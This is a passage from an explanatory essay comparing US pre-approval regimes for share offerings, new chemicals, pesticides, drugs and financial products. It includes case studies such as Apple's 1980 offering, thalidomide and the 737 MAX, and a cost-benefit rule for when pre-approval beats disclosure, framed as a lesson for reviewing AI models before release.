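The shutdown lasted 43 days, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). Companies had filed more than 900 registration statements by the time the staff returned on 13 November. *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025) reproduces the staff's instructions for handling them. Filings without a delaying amendment would still take effect after 20 days, and the staff would review the others in the order they had arrived. The staff also reminded companies that they remained liable for false or misleading statements in filings that took effect automatically.

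During the previous long shutdown, in 2018 and 2019, many companies removed the delaying amendment and then put it back when the SEC reopened, according to *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025). Their decision to put it back is not good evidence of how much they valued the review itself, because at that time companies that went ahead without staff review also had to fix their price early. Some may also have thought that investors would trust a reviewed document more.

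After the offering, investors who relied on a false registration statement when buying shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. The company must also file regular reports with the SEC.

### Massachusetts and Apple

Some states still judge the merits of an offering, as many of the early "blue sky" laws did. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, officials in these "merit review" states can block a sale whose terms they consider unfair to investors, even if the company has disclosed everything.

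The best-known example is Apple Computer's first public offering, in December 1980. The price of $22 a share valued the company at roughly 100 times its profit for the year, and Massachusetts barred individual investors in the state from taking part. A Wall Street Journal report from the day of the offering, quoted in Blue Mass Group's *MA regulators barred sale of Apple stock to public in 1980* (2011), said the state's rules were "aimed at weeding out highfliers that don't have solid earnings foundations". According to R Street Institute's *If we had it to do over again*, a state official also told the newspaper that Massachusetts should have barred Genentech, a biotechnology company that had gone public earlier that year. Roche completed a $46.8 billion purchase of Genentech 28 years later.

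Critics of merit review like this story, but it covers two of the most successful companies of their generation, and nobody remembers the failures that the same rules kept out. A limit on price relative to earnings blocks expensive young companies whether they would go on to succeed like Apple or go bankrupt. Judging the rule would require adding up the gains and losses on every offering it blocked.

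In 1996 Congress stopped states from reviewing offerings of shares listed on the main national exchanges, so Massachusetts could not bar an offering of Apple shares today. Some states still use merit review for smaller offerings. The SEC counted about 40 states that used it in 1997, according to the law professor Rutheford Campbell.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

A company that wants to make a chemical not already on EPA's inventory must send the agency a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before production starts. The notice describes the chemical's structure, uses, expected volume and by-products, and how workers might come into contact with it. The company must include any test results it has, but the law sets no minimum list of tests. EPA therefore often estimates the danger using data on similar chemicals and computer models, as a U.S. Senate report describes. EPA then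 decides whether the chemical presents what the law calls an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment.

Until June 2016, the company could begin production after 90 days unless EPA acted, although EPA could extend the period to 180 days for good cause. Congress reversed this default with the *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016). EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before anyone can sell it, and must judge the risk without considering costs.

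Suppose a company invents an additive that makes electronic coatings dry faster. It knows the additive's melting point and has tested whether it irritates skin, but not what happens when workers inhale it. EPA's chemists notice that the additive resembles a substance that damaged rats' lungs.

| | Under the old law | Under the present law |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | The company files its notice. | The company files its notice. |
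| **EPA wants a lung study** | EPA must propose an order by day 45. If the company objects, EPA has to ask a court for an injunction. | EPA must restrict or forbid production if it lacks the information to judge the risk. It can demand the study first. |
| **Day 90, and EPA has neither decided nor extended the deadline** | The company may start production. | The company has to keep waiting. |
| **Day 400, and EPA still has not decided** | Workers may have inhaled the additive for ten months. | No worker has inhaled it, but a harmless and useful product may be sitting on the shelf. |

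Under the old law, EPA needed some evidence of risk or large-scale exposure to demand a lung study, but without the study it might struggle to show a risk. A company with few test results could therefore be in a stronger position than one that had looked for problems. Many companies did agree to restrictions, or to pause the 90-day limit while they talked to EPA, because they wanted to stay on good terms with the agency or avoid a court case. The limit still gave them the advantage in those talks.

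Under the present law, EPA's delay hurts the company more than it hurts EPA. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still make a finding, according to JD Supra's *TSCA Reform*. The refund does not let the company start production. Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a campaign group, welcomed the change because it let EPA take more time when needed.

### What EPA has decided since 2016

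Before the change, EPA made a risk determination for about 20% of new chemicals and dropped the other 80% from further review, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Staff usually took an initial look at the dropped chemicals, but EPA did not have to record a conclusion that they were safe. Having to decide every case increased the number of determinations about fivefold.

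By 1 July 2025 EPA had completed 2,299 reviews under the new law:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed without restrictions** | 787 | 34% |
| **Allowed with restrictions** | 1,016 | 44% |
| **Not allowed, or not until the company supplies more information** | 23 | 1% |
| **Withdrawn by the company** | 473 | 21% |

EPA refused very little, but this understates its influence, because some companies probably withdrew when they expected a refusal or costly restrictions. A typical restriction might require workers to wear respirators or forbid releases to rivers. In March 2024, a federal appeals court struck down nine of the 23 refusals. Those nine orders concerned a company that had been treating plastic containers with fluorine for decades, and the court held that EPA could not call this a new use.

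Outcomes also changed a lot between administrations under the same statute. EPA allowed 66% of the chemicals whose reviews it completed in 2019 to go on sale without restrictions, but only 19% in 2024. The chemicals may have differed, but the size of the change suggests that "unreasonable risk" leaves much to the judgment of whoever runs the agency. The share has remained low. In roughly the first half of 2026, EPA found only 13 new chemicals or microorganisms unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), and every other completed determination led to an order.

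EPA routinely misses the 90-day deadline. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers and wants faster reviews, counted 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026 in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). Of these, 416 had passed the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. Another passage on the same page gives slightly lower figures. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported 571 pending submissions on 1 June, a figure that is probably higher because it includes applications for exemptions.

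Companies cause some of this delay. On 1 July 2025, 145 of the 436 pending notices were on hold because companies had not yet supplied information or signed an order that EPA had offered them. EPA also has fewer people to do the work. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators in March 2026 that the office responsible for these reviews had lost about 40 staff since then, according to Chemical Processing's *TSCA Reform Draft Sparks Senate Debate Over Chemical Safety, Innovation*.

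Funding for reviews is also uncertain. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that EPA's authority to charge companies for reviews was due to end in September 2026, and that Congress extended it only to 11 December. Committees in both chambers have drafted changes to the review process. Freedhoff warned that the Senate draft would let a chemical skip review if it counted as equivalent to one already on the inventory, even though EPA has never reviewed most of the chemicals listed there.

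A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can already take a faster route by applying for an exemption, which EPA is supposed to decide on within 30 days. Exemption requests make up more than half of all applications, and EPA granted 79% of those it finished reviewing between June 2016 and July 2025. In August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected environmental groups' attempt to bar exemptions for all chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living tissue. EPA may keep judging these chemicals case by case, according to National Law Review's *No Ban, No Problem*.

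Opponents of a chemical can also challenge its approval in court. In August 2026, two campaign groups asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Such cases were much harder to bring when EPA could let the 90-day review period run out, because there was no written finding for a judge to examine.

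A company that gets through the review must tell EPA when production begins. EPA then adds the chemical to its inventory, and any other company can make it without a new notice. To keep its restrictions from binding only the first manufacturer, EPA usually also issues a rule that requires others to notify it before they use the chemical in a way the restrictions do not allow. It published 64 such final rules in the first half of 2026.

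### Pesticides

EPA requires much more from a company that wants to sell a pesticide. Because pesticides are meant to kill and farmers spray them on food, Congress did not let manufacturers choose which tests to run. For a new active ingredient used on crops, a company may have to submit more than a hundred studies on subjects such as cancer, birth defects, harm to fish and bees, and how much of the chemical stays on the harvested food. The company pays for the studies and pays EPA a fee.

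A second company that wants to sell a similar product can rely on the first company's studies, but may have to share the cost. Without this rule, companies would save money by letting a competitor do the testing.

EPA may register a pesticide only if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which by law includes risks to people. EPA must also weigh the pesticide's economic and social benefits, which the test for industrial chemicals does not require. It may therefore approve a somewhat dangerous insecticide that saves a crop nothing else can protect. Congress set a stricter standard for residues on food in 1996, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. EPA also approves the label, and a farmer who sprays more than the label allows breaks federal law.

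EPA aims to decide on a new active ingredient for use on food within about two years, though it and the applicant can agree to extend that target. If EPA makes no decision, the company still cannot sell the product.

Conditional registration softens this requirement by letting a company sell a pesticide while some of the required studies are unfinished. For a new active ingredient, EPA must find that the company has not had enough time to produce the missing data, that using the pesticide in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm, and that its use is in the public interest. Farmers get a useful product sooner, but EPA has to decide without all the evidence.

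In 2003 EPA conditionally registered clothianidin, an insecticide used to coat seeds, and asked Bayer for a field study of its long-term effects on honeybees. EPA first accepted Bayer's study, but in 2010 its scientists found flaws in the design and downgraded it. By then farmers had been using the product for seven years. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA could not reliably track whether companies had delivered the required studies.

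Judges have sometimes enforced the conditions themselves. In 2017 a federal appeals court cancelled the conditional registration of a product that uses tiny silver particles to protect fabrics and plastics from bacteria. EPA had argued that the product was in the public interest because manufacturers would use less silver overall, but the agency had no good evidence that they would switch from older silver products.

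After registration, companies must report new evidence of harm, and EPA must reconsider each pesticide at least every 15 years. Cancelling a registration can be slow because the company may demand a hearing, and it usually keeps selling the pesticide until the hearing ends. EPA therefore has far more power before approval than after.

### Drugs

The FDA's review of a new drug begins years before the company applies to sell it. After tests in the laboratory and on animals, the company must file an application to test the drug on people. It may begin those tests 30 days later unless the FDA objects, whereas it will need explicit approval to sell the drug. More is at stake in a sale, which may expose millions of patients, than in an early trial, which exposes a few dozen informed volunteers.

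Trials usually have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and any obvious dangers. In Phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the FDA's final decision. The agency has estimated that about 70% move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. Together, these rates imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs get through all three phases. Companies abandon most of the others, after disappointing results or because they expect too little profit. Much of pre-approval's effect on drug companies' behaviour therefore comes long before the FDA decides whether to approve a drug.

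The company pays for the trials and sends the FDA the results, its proposed label, and details of how it makes the drug. The company must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and show that the drug is safe for its intended use. No drug is completely safe, so in practice the FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Traditionally the FDA wanted two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence.

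The FDA checks the applicant's summary of the trials because the applicant runs them. Companies normally submit data on individual patients, which agency statisticians can reanalyse, and inspectors visit some of the hospitals where the trials took place.

The drug law changed in the same way as the chemicals law, but half a century earlier. Under the Act of 1938, a company only had to show that a new drug was safe, and could sell it 60 days after applying unless the FDA intervened. An FDA reviewer with doubts had to keep finding the application incomplete to keep the drug off the market, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide in 1960 and 1961. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove effectiveness as well, and to wait for explicit approval before selling a new drug.

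This left companies with no protection against a slow agency. In the late 1980s a typical review took more than two years. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines for most applications. The fee for an application with data from human trials now exceeds $4 million, whatever the result. For an entirely new drug, the FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to finish a standard review in ten months or a priority review in six.

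These deadlines are only goals, and if the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated new goals, so the agency has a strong reason to meet the current ones. Critics worry that this makes it too eager to please the companies that pay for its staff. The EPA's chemicals office also charges fees but misses most of its deadlines, which suggests that fees speed up a review only if they pay for enough reviewers.

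The FDA also has a version of conditional registration, called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, but must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Some companies took years over these trials, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug.

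Drugs need monitoring after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases in a trial of 3,000 people taking it is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. Companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them. The FDA can demand new studies, change the label or withdraw approval.

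### Financial products that need no approval

The CFPB has no general power to approve financial products before sale, but it can investigate later if it suspects that a product breaks the law. Some companies want to know in advance whether a product is legal, particularly when an old law fits a new product badly, so the CFPB experimented with voluntary forms of approval.

In a no-action letter, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) promised not to bring supervisory or enforcement actions over a product described in a company's application. It gave the first in 2017 to Upstart, which uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. In 2019 it revised the policy and added a "compliance assistance sandbox", in which companies could test a product under agreed conditions with temporary protection from liability under certain laws. Companies did not need either one to sell a product,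 so a company that received no answer could still go ahead and take the legal risk.

Upstart's case showed how hard it is to approve a product that keeps changing. In 2022 the company wanted to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB said it needed time to review them, and Upstart asked to end its no-action letter early so that it could make the changes. That September, the CFPB let its no-action letter and sandbox policies expire. It said they had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers and fell short on transparency, according to ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022).

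The CFPB revived both policies in January 2025 with stricter conditions. It would refuse applications from former CFPB lawyers acting as a company's outside counsel. It also provided for letters to lapse automatically, to stop companies from negotiating terms for one product and then selling another, as Banking Dive reported. But new leaders could withdraw the policies immediately because they were policy statements, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) pointed out. The CFPB's new leaders withdrew both on 12 May 2025.

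A no-action letter, which is a promise not to sue, is valuable only if a company fears a lawsuit. The CFPB began only one public enforcement action from July 2025 to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). Few lenders would now go to much trouble to get a letter, although a future director could object to a product already on sale.

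### The four reviews side by side

Congress changed the law for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016 so that a product could no longer go on the market just because the agency had not objected. Since 1933, it has let share offerings go ahead if the regulator does not object. Anyone who drafts a law on reviewing AI models before release has to choose between these two rules.

| | SEC: share offerings | EPA: new chemicals | EPA: pesticides | FDA: drugs |
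|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company submits** | Audited accounts and a description of the business and its risks | The chemical's structure, uses and volume, and any test results it has | A prescribed set of studies and a proposed label | Results of animal and human trials, manufacturing details and a proposed label |
| **Who pays for the evidence** | The company | The company, but EPA fills many gaps with its own estimates | The company, sometimes with later competitors | The company |
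| **Legal test** | The document is complete and not misleading | No unreasonable risk, ignoring costs | No unreasonable harm, after weighing benefits, and a stricter test for food | Safe, with substantial evidence that it works |
| **Clock** | 20 days, which companies usually waive | 90 days, or up to 180 with an extension | About two years for a new ingredient used on food | About 12 months for a standard review of a new drug, or 8 for a priority one |
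| **If the agency stays silent** | The company may sell, unless it has waived the 20-day rule | The company must wait | The company must wait | The company must wait, but may start human trials after 30 days |
| **After approval** | Regular public reports, and liability for false statements | Notice that production has begun, and any restrictions EPA imposed | Reports of harm, any missing studies, and a new review at least every 15 years | Reports of side effects, and further trials if the FDA requires them |

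## What pre-approval prevents, what it costs and when it beats disclosure

An agency that reviews products before sale can mistakenly approve a harmful product, or refuse or delay one that would have done good. If it demands more evidence, it will usually approve fewer harmful products but hold up more good ones. More staff or better tests can reduce both mistakes, but they cost money.

### Why officials fear a harmful approval more

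When regulators approve a harmful product, the victims are visible. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea, injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Their parents knew what had caused the injuries and which authorities had allowed the drug. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept thalidomide off the US market.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year and the FDA takes two years longer than necessary to approve it. About 2,000 people die because of the delay, but their families know only that they had heart attacks. Most of the families have never heard of the drug, and nobody can say which patients it would have saved. An official who cares about the agency's reputation therefore has a strong reason to ask for one more study.

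Patients can press an agency to move faster if they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its reviews. Deadlines also make delay easier to see. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) points out that anyone can tell when an agency has missed one, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to emerge and is hard to measure. An agency that could lose funding for being late may therefore start to approve products too quickly.

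The FDA has faced both complaints for decades. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, there is no obvious way to decide which side is right. Several economists have tried to find out.

### New drugs after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) studied the 1962 law that made companies prove a new drug works before selling it. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 each year from 1963 to 1970.

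To estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. Fifteen years of data is not much to base such a projection on, but a comparison with Britain also suggested that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States had 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971.

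Losing these drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman assumed that doctors would discover within four years whether a drug worked. If companies had sold many useless drugs before 1962, those drugs should have lost market share over that time. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had the same share of their markets, 8.3%, after four years as after one.

He also looked at lists of drugs that California and Illinois would pay for, which expert committees had helped choose. If the law had screened out useless drugs, drugs introduced after it should have appeared on the lists more often than earlier ones. They appeared less often in California (29%, compared with 43%) and about as often in Illinois (27%, compared with 31%).

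Peltzman then estimated what patients had lost in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. After subtracting the money saved on useless drugs, he found that the law still cost consumers about $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

Doctors may not learn from experience that a drug is dangerous. In the 1980s, many doctors gave encainide or flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A trial then found that 7.7% of patients taking them died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. A doctor with 50 such patients would have seen about four deaths instead of one or two, too small a difference to notice among people who were already ill.

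Later evidence also suggests that useless drugs were more common than Peltzman's market figures implied. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984, it had classified 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older ingredients. Peltzman's main estimate left out such combinations, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

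Peltzman's estimate also leaves out safety. Including it would not necessarily justify the 1962 law, because the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the earlier law. The thalidomide case supports reviewing drugs for safety, but it is less informative about whether companies should also have to prove that their drugs work.

### Faster reviews and approvals just before a deadline

Congress introduced fees and deadlines for FDA drug reviews in 1992, and the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The change let researchers study the harm from delay while review stayed in place.

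Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to compare what patients gained from earlier access with what they lost from unsafe drugs. They estimated that faster review had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000. They deliberately set the second figure high by attributing every later safety withdrawal to faster review and assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

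The comparison still omits some harm, because a drug can injure patients and stay on sale with a stronger warning. The gains are also economic values that the researchers converted into years of life, rather than a count of patients who survived. Philipson and Sun put the benefit of faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Faster review comes out slightly ahead even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost.

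Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) reported a possible drawback of the deadlines after comparing drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs.

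The 2011 study by Carpenter and different colleagues examined the timing of approvals in a larger set of 1,034 drugs. An urgent drug with a six-month deadline, if still waiting, was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak had existed before the deadlines. For drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the deadlines left reviewers too little time to settle the label and plan how to manage known risks.

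Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalysed the data with corrections and more control variables and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side of this dispute was entirely detached. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that a separate team later studied 222 drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and again found more safety problems among those approved near a deadline. The link now looks more likely than not to be real, but its cause is still uncertain.

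Even so, faster review could be a net benefit. The FDA could save many lives by hiring reviewers and still make poor decisions in the last weeks before a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm.

Many safety problems are also found only after approval. About a third of the 222 drugs had a new safety problem after approval, although only three of the 123 recorded events were withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 69% of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later needed some safety action, mostly new warnings. Even a slow review would have missed the rarest of these problems.

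### The Boeing 737 MAX

A reviewer also needs independence from the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can use it, but it has long authorized employees of Boeing and other manufacturers to do part of the checking. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials could, but they work for a company that wants the certificate as soon as possible.

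The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. It was the twelfth aircraft derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used readings from only one of them.

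In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. Both times, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had an early warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no evidence that they had told the agency. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness,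 as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, but the basic facts about MCAS are not in serious dispute.

FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but didn't ground the aircraft until after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

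Flying had become much safer over decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff, so delegation does not always fail. But an agency that delegates needs enough of its own experts to notice when an important test result is missing. Without them, the certificate may make matters worse, because airlines, pilots and foreign regulators trust a review that nobody independent has done. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who would act on its behalf.

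### Strict rules for new products, lenient ones for old

When new products face a stricter review than old ones, companies have a reason to keep updating an old product, even if a new one would be safer. Boeing had a commercial reason to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft, because a modified design needed a less extensive review and airlines wanted to avoid expensive retraining. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the modified version, the 737 MAX.

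Chemicals show the problem more clearly. When Congress created the review of new chemicals in 1976, it let companies keep selling about 62,000 existing ones without review, including asbestos, which causes cancer. EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later because EPA had not justified it well enough. The agency did not issue another broad ban until 2024. A company that invented a safer substitute during those years would still have had to send EPA a notice and wait.

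A good review would compare a new product with whatever people would use without it. Suppose an old solvent causes ten serious illnesses a year and a new one would cause two. A reviewer who looks only at the new solvent would think that refusing it prevents two illnesses a year. But if factories keep using the old one, a year's delay causes eight more illnesses than approval would.

Congress can reduce the imbalance by ordering reviews of old products, but the reviews take time. In 1988 it gave EPA ten years to reexamine about 700 older pesticide ingredients, and EPA took about twice as long. Reviewing everything at once would also take staff away from new products, some of which might replace the most dangerous old ones.

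### Evidence that companies produce because they have to

Drug trials produce knowledge, though Peltzman's study treats their cost mainly as a burden. Without a legal requirement, companies might run too few trials, because competitors can learn from a large trial that one company paid for. A company may also avoid a trial because a bad result would hurt sales. A regulator's power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to do the research anyway, because they can't sell a drug until they have done it.

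Peltzman considered a version of this argument in a footnote. Patients and doctors might want an independent judgment of new drugs, but a private evaluator would struggle to make everyone who used its findings pay for them. If drug companies paid, buyers would have reason to distrust the results. Compulsory review could therefore make new drugs more valuable to buyers and lead companies to develop more of them. Peltzman rejected this argument for the 1962 law because, after the law, new drugs won a smaller share of the market and their prices did not rise relative to those of older drugs.

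That test measures only what doctors prescribed, and they may not have understood how much the evidence had improved. It also leaves out the benefit to patients who avoid a drug because a trial showed it didn't work.

"Off-label" prescribing offers a more direct comparison. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others that the FDA has not reviewed. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which sets out the case against the FDA, treats this as a natural experiment in a less regulated market. Off-label use helps some patients, especially those with rare diseases that no company would pay to study. But Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 73% of off-label prescriptions for common drugs had little or no scientific support.

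This benefit depends on companies producing the right evidence. The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for patients with more serious heartbeat problems, partly because the drugs suppressed irregular beats. Only the later trial tested whether heart attack survivors lived longer. An agency that asks for the wrong test may give a dangerous product more credibility than it deserves.

### Acting before harm or suing after it

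Like review and disclosure, the threat of lawsuits can make companies careful, if they expect to pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared this threat with rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, and identified four factors that matter in choosing between them.

Lawsuits work better when the company knows more than the regulator about its risks and how to reduce them, because each company can then choose its own precautions. They also cost less to administer, because courts deal only with cases where someone has been harmed, while a regulator must also deal with safe companies.

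The case for acting in advance is also stronger when a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes, or when victims may never sue. They may not sue because an illness appears 20 years later or has several possible causes, or because each of a million people loses too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

Limited assets can seriously weaken the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the danger entirely would be worth it to society, but the company would save money by leaving it out. Insurance could help, but only if the company has to buy enough of it.

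Shavell concluded that using both methods often makes sense. His argument supports safety rules in general rather than pre-approval specifically, since a government can also inspect companies or set standards without reviewing each product. Disclosure can make lawsuits more effective by helping victims find out who harmed them, but it doesn't give a bankrupt company the money to compensate them.

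### A break-even rule

A simple rule can combine these considerations. Pre-approval does better than disclosure if

p × H × (s − d) > (1 − p) × (D + f × V) + C

The left side is the additional harm a review is expected to prevent. The right side is the review's expected cost, including delays to harmless products and wrongful refusals. All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
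|---|---|---|
| **p** | Chance that the product is harmful | To be found |
| **H** | Harm it causes if nobody intervenes | $100 billion |
| **s** | Share of that harm that review prevents | 0.5 |
| **d** | Share that disclosure prevents | 0.1 |
| **D** | Cost of delaying a harmless product | $0.8 billion |
| **f** | Chance that the agency wrongly refuses a harmless product | 0.02 |
| **V** | Value lost if it does | $10 billion |
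| **C** | Extra administrative cost of review | 0 |

If the product is harmful, review prevents $50 billion of harm and disclosure prevents $10 billion, so review is better by $40 billion. If the product is harmless, review costs an average of $1 billion, made up of $0.8 billion in delay and $0.2 billion (0.02 × $10 billion) in wrongful refusals.

The two sides are equal when 40p = 1 − p, so p = 1/41, or about 2.4%. Review is better if the chance of harm is higher than this. At 5%, it prevents an extra $2 billion of harm and costs $0.95 billion. At 1%, it prevents an extra $0.4 billion and costs $0.99 billion.

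The answer depends heavily on what disclosure can achieve. If disclosure prevents 40% of the harm instead of 10%, review is better by only $10 billion when the product is harmful. The break-even chance then rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Changing one of the other values at a time gives these results:

| Change from the first example | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|
| **None** | 2.4% |
| **Disclosure prevents 40% of the harm** | 9.1% |
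| **Review prevents only 20% of the harm** | 9.1% |
| **The delay costs three times as much** | 6.1% |
| **The agency wrongly refuses 20% of harmless products** | 6.5% |
| **The possible harm is $5 billion** | 33% |

Only the difference between s and d matters here, so making review less effective raises the threshold exactly as much as making disclosure more effective by the same amount. If review prevents no more harm than disclosure, it is never worth the extra cost, however dangerous the product. The quality of the agency's staff therefore matters a great deal.

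The value of s should include harm that companies prevent before they apply, by dropping a dangerous product or fixing a fault they found in a required test. The value of d will vary by industry. In Baker and colleagues' national study, health violations fell by about a third among water suppliers that had to publish their reports, but d would probably be lower for a harm that happens only once.

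### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a product as either harmful or harmless, but many products both help and harm. A cancer drug may cure some patients and kill others, so delaying it hurts the patients it would have cured. The rule also counts only products that companies submit. Much of the loss that Peltzman estimated came from drugs that never reached the market, including some that companies may never have tried to develop.

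Irreversible harm is harder to account for. If officials delay a safe product by mistake, the company can usually still sell it later, but nobody can bring back an extinct species or people killed in an accident. Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed that it can be worth waiting before an irreversible step if better information is likely to arrive, even for people who don't mind taking risks. Irreversibility also lowers d, because readers usually react too late.

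But waiting is valuable only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and nobody does while an application sits unread in a queue. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because some patients may die before a treatment becomes available. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought net benefits on an unprecedented scale.

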